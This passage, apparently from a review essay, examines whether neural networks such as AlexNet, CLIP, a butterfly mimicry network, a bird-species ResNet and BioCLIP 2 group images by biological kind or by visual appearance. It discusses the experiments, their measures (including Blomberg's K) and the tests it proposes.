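The two patterns overlap because both put animals far from ordinary objects. With 33 images in each group, a network that grouped every lookalike perfectly with the objects would still have a correlation of 0.09 with the animal pattern, so the ordinary AlexNet's 0.07 doesn't mean that it treated lookalikes as slightly animal-like.

Fine-tuning the network with lookalikes labelled as animals raised this correlation to 0.57 on images it hadn't seen in training. The researchers retrained only the last two layers, so the earlier layers must already have contained the information needed to separate most lookalikes from ordinary objects, just as earlier layers already contained the information needed for Waterbirds.

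The figures for the fine-tuned networks are not quite comparable with the others. The ordinary AlexNet gives each image 1,000 scores, while a network fine-tuned on two categories gives it two. The correlation between two pairs of scores is always 1 or −1, unless the scores in a pair are equal, so the distance shows only whether two images received the same label. The 0.57 therefore mostly measures how often the network gave new lookalikes the label it had been trained to give them. In the layer before the output, which has many more units, the trends were similar but weaker.

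The network might also have learned something other than animal form. Duyck and colleagues took their training photographs of animals and objects from an existing collection, Caltech-256, but found the lookalikes by searching the web. A network could learn to recognise the web pictures as a separate type that shares a label with animals. One result suggests that it learned more than this. On the 27 older pictures, which came from a different source, its distances correlated at 0.18 with activity in the front part of the visual region that the earlier study examined, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary AlexNet, though 0.18 is still low.

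The other training methods address possible explanations for the difference between networks and visual cortex. Fine-tuning on animals and objects without lookalikes tested whether a sharper division between the two would help, but it moved the lookalikes further from the animals, from 1.18 to 1.62 times the average distance between images. Training on repainted photographs made AlexNet rely more on shape but hardly moved the lookalikes. Adding feedback connections didn't help either, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that the animal-like response in people begins too early to depend on feedback.

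Duyck and colleagues conclude that people probably acquire this tendency from experience with toys and other animal-shaped things, which infants often encounter before the real animals. They acknowledge that evolution could also have produced it, since mistaking a predator for a rock is more dangerous than the reverse. Their experiment shows that training on lookalikes can produce the effect in a network, but it doesn't establish how the effect arises in people.

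CLIP's correlations with the two patterns were almost equal. Duyck and colleagues describe its lookalikes as midway between animals and objects, but a network that put the lookalikes in a group of their own, equally far from both, would also have equal correlations. Captions generated from CLIP's embeddings give a better idea of what it represents. For seven of the nine older lookalikes, the caption mentioned both an animal and an object. One described the cow-shaped mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it, which is better than "cow" or "mug" alone. Another described a large owl sitting on a table, so a caption that mentions both things doesn't necessarily relate them correctly.

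Networks can resemble people more closely on a related illusion, the tendency to see faces in ordinary objects. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) report that this tendency emerges in networks trained to recognise both faces and objects. This doesn't conflict with the results for lookalikes, because a network can match people on this illusion and still represent the object more like other objects than like a face, as visual cortex does.

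### Kind, material or setting

The networks may have grouped lookalikes with objects because they sorted the pictures by kind, at least as far as separating animals from artefacts. Or they may have responded to surface cues that a cow-shaped mug shares with other mugs but not with cows, such as a glaze, a handle or an indoor setting. The two explanations predict different answers for a china cow in a meadow or a living cow in a kitchen.

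The studies controlled some of these cues. Bracci and colleagues used greyscale pictures, so colour can't explain the results for their nine sets. AlexNet still grouped lookalikes with objects after training on repainted photographs made it rely more on shape, which is evidence against a preference for texture as the main cause. But a cow-shaped mug is also partly mug-shaped, so a network that relies on shape wouldn't necessarily group it with cows.

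Bracci and colleagues also matched each lookalike to its object, pairing the cow-shaped mug with a mug, for example. This makes the brain scan result more striking, because the lookalikes activated an animal-like pattern despite their similarities to the objects. But it makes the network result less striking, because the matching gives even a network that doesn't represent kinds more visible features for grouping the lookalike with the object. Duyck and colleagues describe no matching of materials or backgrounds for their larger set, so the second reading remains possible.

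*Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images* (Boger and Firestone, 2026) tested people with a much tighter control for appearance. It used visual anagrams that change when turned, rather than when cut up and rearranged. One picture looks like a dog when upright and like a boot after a quarter turn. Others switch between an elephant and a sofa, or a rabbit and a pair of shoes. Since the animal and the object are the same picture, they have the same colours, textures and fine detail.

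In one experiment, participants saw a target and then had to find it among six pictures. They were 108 milliseconds faster when the target was an animal among objects, or an object among animals, than when all six were animals or all six were objects. In a memory experiment, participants were 3.7 percentage points more accurate at noticing that a picture had changed if an animal had become an object or the reverse.

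Turning a picture changes its orientation and proportions, so Boger and Firestone tested whether this explained the effect. They asked 145 people to search through the complete pictures and through rough silhouettes, which had the same orientations and proportions but were too indistinct to recognise. The advantage was 76 milliseconds for the pictures and only 2 for the silhouettes. In another experiment, written words such as "dog" and "boot" produced no advantage, so knowing what the words mean doesn't explain the effect either. Every object in their set was manufactured, so Boger and Firestone acknowledge that the effect could depend on whether things are natural or manufactured instead of on animacy.

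They tested no networks, but the same pictures would rule out glaze, fur and background as explanations for how a network groups images. The pictures wouldn't show whether a network sorts by appearance or by kind, because when the dog becomes a boot, what the picture appears to show and what it depicts change together. Testing that requires lookalikes, with the other cues varied separately. For example, researchers could photograph living cows, ordinary farm equipment and furry life-sized model cows in the same field. A network that sorted by fur, form or setting would group the models with the living cows. A network that grouped them with the equipment would need another cue, such as visible seams.

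### Butterflies that share a wing pattern

Living species allow a cleaner test, because an animal belongs to its species by descent, regardless of how it looks. The table shows what a network's distances should be in each of two cases, when they follow descent and when they follow appearance. Cryptic species are distinct species that look the same.

| Pair | If distance follows descent | If distance follows appearance |
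|---|---|---|
| Two subspecies of one butterfly with different wing patterns | Close | Far apart |
| Two butterfly species with the same wing pattern | Further apart | Close |
| Two cryptic species | In separate groups | Mixed together |
| A juvenile and an adult of one bird species | Close | Far apart |

*Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are butterflies from Central and South America. Both taste bad, and where they live together they often have the same wing pattern, so a bird that learns to avoid one also avoids the other. Biologists call this Müllerian mimicry. The two species don't interbreed, and each has many subspecies with different patterns, so a butterfly may look more like a member of the other species than like many of its own.

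In *Deep learning on butterfly phenotypes tests evolution's oldest mathematical model*, Hoyal Cuthill, Guttenberg and colleagues (2019) trained a network on photographs showing the upper and lower sides of the wings of 1,234 museum butterfly specimens from 38 subspecies. At each step, the network received two photographs of the same subspecies and one of another. Training moved photographs of the same subspecies closer together in the embedding and photographs of different subspecies further apart. The network then named the subspecies correctly for 86% of new photographs, compared with about 5% for guessing.

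In the embedding, mimics from different species were closer together than other pairs of subspecies, including pairs within the same species. Where appearance and descent conflicted, the distances reflected appearance, so a tree built from them joined the mimics instead of separating the two species.

This result is more informative because the researchers labeled the images by subspecies and not by species. The network therefore received no reward for placing two subspecies of *H. erato* near each other. Mimics had different labels, so training pushed them apart like any other two subspecies. Their closeness can't have come from the labels. The experiment doesn't show how the embedding would look if the researchers had used species labels.

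The network could hardly have reached 86% without distinguishing many of the mimics, and some directions in its embedding did separate the two species. It had therefore learned visible differences between them, but these affected the overall distances less than wing pattern did. Training a linear probe to classify species on some mimics and testing it on others would show whether those differences are the same across subspecies.

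Hoyal Cuthill and colleagues also compared trees built from the embedding with trees built from genes. Within each species, the embedding trees matched trees from the genes that control wing colour better than trees from genes unrelated to it. The embedding therefore reflected the ancestry of the wing pattern more closely than the ancestry of the butterfly as a whole.

### Measuring relatedness in bird embeddings

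Most animals aren't mimics, and across a large group such as birds, relatives usually resemble one another. Biologists say a trait has phylogenetic signal if closely related species have more similar values for it than species chosen at random.

The usual measure, Blomberg's K, compares a trait with what a simple model of evolution predicts. In this model, called Brownian motion, the trait changes by small random steps, and two lineages change independently once they have split. The expected squared difference between two species is then proportional to the time since their split, so it is four times as large after 40 million years as after 10 million. Let V be the variation among species and V_tree the variation left after correcting for shared ancestry. Then

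K = (V / V_tree)_observed / (V / V_tree)_expected.

If relatives are alike, correcting for ancestry removes much of the variation, so the observed ratio is large. K is 1 if relatives are as similar as the model predicts, below 1 if they are less similar, and above 1 if they are more similar.

*Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning* (Sun, 2026) applied a version of this measure to a ResNet-34 trained to recognise more than 10,000 bird species. The network treated each species as a separate category and received no information about families or orders. Its accuracy on validation photographs was 87.6%. Sun represented each species by its 512 final-layer weights, the w_k in the formula for a category's score. Each of these vectors describes the features the network uses to recognise a species, and is not an embedding of an individual photograph.

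For 198 species with a known evolutionary tree, K was 0.415 overall. When Sun shuffled the species on the tree 999 times, the highest K was 0.363. The signal is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the overall K is less than half the value expected under Brownian motion and not far above the highest value from the shuffles.

In a further analysis, the first axis had a K of 2.08. Sun interprets this as evidence that the network has separated traits inherited from a common ancestor from traits that evolved independently. But the analysis rotates the data to give the first axis as much phylogenetic signal as possible, so a high first value and lower later ones are partly a product of the method. Even with shuffled species, the first axis reached 1.33. The excess over 1.33 is evidence that the vectors contain information about descent.

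### Why relatives in the right places are weak evidence

Phylogenetic signal, like a tree of categories, can arise from appearance alone. Two species of duck have webbed feet, flat bills and similar bodies because they inherited them from a common ancestor, so even a simple measure of bill shape might have a high K.

Researchers can similarly confuse appearance with kind when they study the brain. *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* (2021) examined visual cortex's apparent tendency to arrange pictures on a scale of animacy. The pictures' resemblance to human faces and bodies explained this scale, which suggests that taxonomy isn't a separate factor.

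The informative cases are birds whose appearance and ancestry suggest different groupings, and the network mostly grouped these by appearance. Tinamous are relatives of ostriches, rheas and kiwis, but they are compact and live on the ground, like partridges. In Sun's tree, their flightless relatives formed a separate group, while the tinamous were deep among the landfowl, the order that includes partridges and chickens. Buttonquails and lyrebirds were also among the landfowl, although they belong to other orders. Swallows were close to swifts, which also catch insects in flight but are not closely related to them.

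Sun counted 533 species that fell in branches where more than 85% of the birds belonged to another order. A network that grouped birds by descent should have put these species elsewhere. But people who classify birds by appearance have made some of the same groupings, and Sun remarks that the network reinvented the classical taxonomy of earlier naturalists. The description fits, because species labels and photographs are enough for a network to discover that ducks form a group, but not to correct the group when molecular evidence contradicts it.

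Sun also argues that the network uses whole body plans rather than texture, because it placed penguins near auks and petrels despite the penguins' unusual feathers. But many of these birds also have dark backs and pale undersides, and people tend to photograph them by the sea. Heat maps covering the whole bird can't establish whether the network used body plans, since they show only which parts of the image affected its output.

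Cryptic species are a harder test than convergent ones such as tinamous and partridges, which people can learn to tell apart. Sun's tree grouped some recently separated cryptic species together, and the network could not distinguish them. They may have had too few training photographs, as Sun suggests, or the photographs may not have shown any difference between them. More photographs could decide between these explanations only if their labels were based on DNA or another source of evidence, because a photographer who can't tell two species apart will mislabel many of the pictures.

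The network also grouped many extinct species together, although they came from different parts of the bird family tree. It was probably responding to the type of picture, since pictures of extinct birds are often skeletons or paintings. Sun removed 249 species from the later analyses, including all the extinct species and some of the new or recently separated ones. This was reasonable in a study of evolution, but the values of K therefore exclude some of the cases where appearance and kind are hardest to separate.

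### What taxonomic names teach

The bird network had to learn any grouping of species without being given one. In *BIOCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on names that include the grouping. They started with a version of CLIP and used 214 million images of organisms from about 952,000 taxa, or named biological groups. The text for an image could be the organism's common name, its scientific name or its full classification from kingdom to species.

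Training moves the embedding z of an image towards the embedding c_s of its correct text and away from those of other texts, by lowering the loss

−log [exp(z · c_s / τ) / Σ_k exp(z · c_k / τ)],

where the constant τ controls how strongly the loss depends on small differences. Two finches in the same genus share every word of their classification except the last, so the model is likely to give them similar text embeddings. Training then draws photographs of the two birds towards similar places. If BioCLIP 2 places relatives close together, the names may have taught it to do so, and a high K would mean less than it does for the bird network.

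The studies of species therefore need to be read with their labels in mind.

| Model | What the labels specified | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly network | The subspecies | The species, and which subspecies are mimics |
| Bird network | The species | Genus, family, order and descent |
| BioCLIP 2 | Names at every level of classification | Beak size, habitat, age and sex |

Gu and colleagues focus on properties that their labels left out. In a two-dimensional plot of embeddings of Darwin's finches, a group of Galápagos birds with varied beaks, the species are arranged by beak size from left to right. The original CLIP's embeddings don't show this order. The plot uses t-SNE, which preserves near neighbours better than overall order, so a correlation between beak size and position in the full embedding would be stronger evidence.

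Even a perfect correlation with beak size wouldn't show whether the model arranges the finches by kind or by appearance. Beak size is visible and helps tell the finches apart, so training the model on their names can lead it to represent beak size. The finches are also close relatives that differ in their beaks, so arranging them by beak size means arranging them by appearance.

The embeddings of freshwater fish also became more distinct from those of other fish as the amount of training data grew. The names don't include habitat, but many families of fish live mainly in one type of water, so grouping fish by family would separate some of them by habitat. To measure what the full classifications contributed, Gu and colleagues trained a smaller version with scientific names only. Its accuracy on a test of fish ecology fell by 1.3 percentage points. This probably understates how much hierarchy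 contributes, because a scientific name still begins with the genus.

### Young birds and adults

Juveniles and adults of one species can look very different, as can males and females. Gu and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on BioCLIP 2's embeddings of one form, such as adults, could recognise the species from the other, such as juveniles. They also tested whether the embeddings still distinguished the two forms. Both results improved with more training data.

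The model places juveniles and adults together partly because their photographs shared a species label in training. It could have learned two separate appearances for that label. To find out whether it had learned how young birds generally differ from adults, researchers would have to remove all the juveniles of some species from training and test the model on those juveniles.

The labels didn't include age or sex, so they can't explain why the difference between the forms survived. Gu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why it can survive training. Suppose the text embeddings for three species are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and adults of the first species have the image embedding (1, 0, 0, 0). If juveniles have (1, 0, 0, 0.3), they get the same scores as the adults for all three species, because the extra 0.3 is at right angles to every text embedding. Removing it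 therefore wouldn't lower the loss.

The researchers checked this by measuring how much of the difference between forms lay within the space spanned by the species:

ρ = |UᵀD|² / |D|²

The columns of D are the differences between forms, those of U are perpendicular directions that span the species, and |·|² is the sum of the squared entries. In the example, ρ is 0. It would be 1 if the juveniles differed from the adults only by being closer to another species. As the argument predicts, ρ fell with more training data. The argument explains why such differences are compatible with a low loss, but not why they become clearer with more data. Gu and colleagues say they haven't proved the latter.

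BioCLIP 2 can thus represent a bird's species and its age in separate directions, so the direction for the species can stay the same while the plumage changes. This comes closer to separating kind from appearance than a single measure of overall similarity could. But the species direction still depends on what the photographs show. If a juvenile shared no visible feature with any bird of its species in the training photographs, nothing in the picture could move its embedding in that species' direction.

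### A visible trace and the kind behind it

A classifier that correctly separates two cryptic butterfly species from photographs relies on a visible trace of the difference between them, perhaps a small wing mark that experts had overlooked. Finding such a mark would be useful, and if it appeared on every member of one species and none of the other, it would be a core feature. But the mark would still be evidence of the species and not what makes a butterfly belong to it, because a butterfly that lost the mark through injury would still belong to the same species.

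A counterfactual edit that removes the mark from photographs of *H. melpomene* could test how the classifier uses it. If the label changed to *H. erato*, the classifier would be relying on the mark. If the label stayed the same, the classifier might be using several other traces instead. Using more traces makes its answers more reliable, especially if one mark is missing or hidden, but a classifier that receives only a photograph has only traces to use.

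Some categories may have no reliable visual features in common. *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a commentary on an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, describes monkeys that learned to sort pictures into two groups and then had to sort new ones. They succeeded with indoor and outdoor scenes and with large and small objects, but failed with objects from Eastern and Western cultures, which people sorted well. Across all the tasks, the monkeys behaved more like networks trained on images alone, and people more like networks trained to match images with text. Text could supply knowledge that the images lack, but because this comparison covers all the tasks together, it doesn't show that text helped with the cultural objects.

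To represent a kind separately from its appearance, a model would have to let other evidence outweigh the picture. Suppose a wing mark favours *H. erato* over *H. melpomene* by 4 to 1, the two species are equally common, and a DNA test that is wrong once in 1,000 times indicates *H. melpomene*. The odds of *H. erato* are then 4 × 0.001/0.999, or about 0.004 to 1. The model should therefore answer "erato" when given only the photograph and switch to "melpomene" when also given the test result.

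Researchers could give a vision-language model every combination of wing mark and DNA result and calculate the effect of each, as in the proposed test with altered raccoons. The DNA report should identify the reference specimen that the sample matches but not its species, so that the model can't copy the answer. The model would then have to work out the specimen's species from a separate record and apply it to a butterfly that looks like another species.
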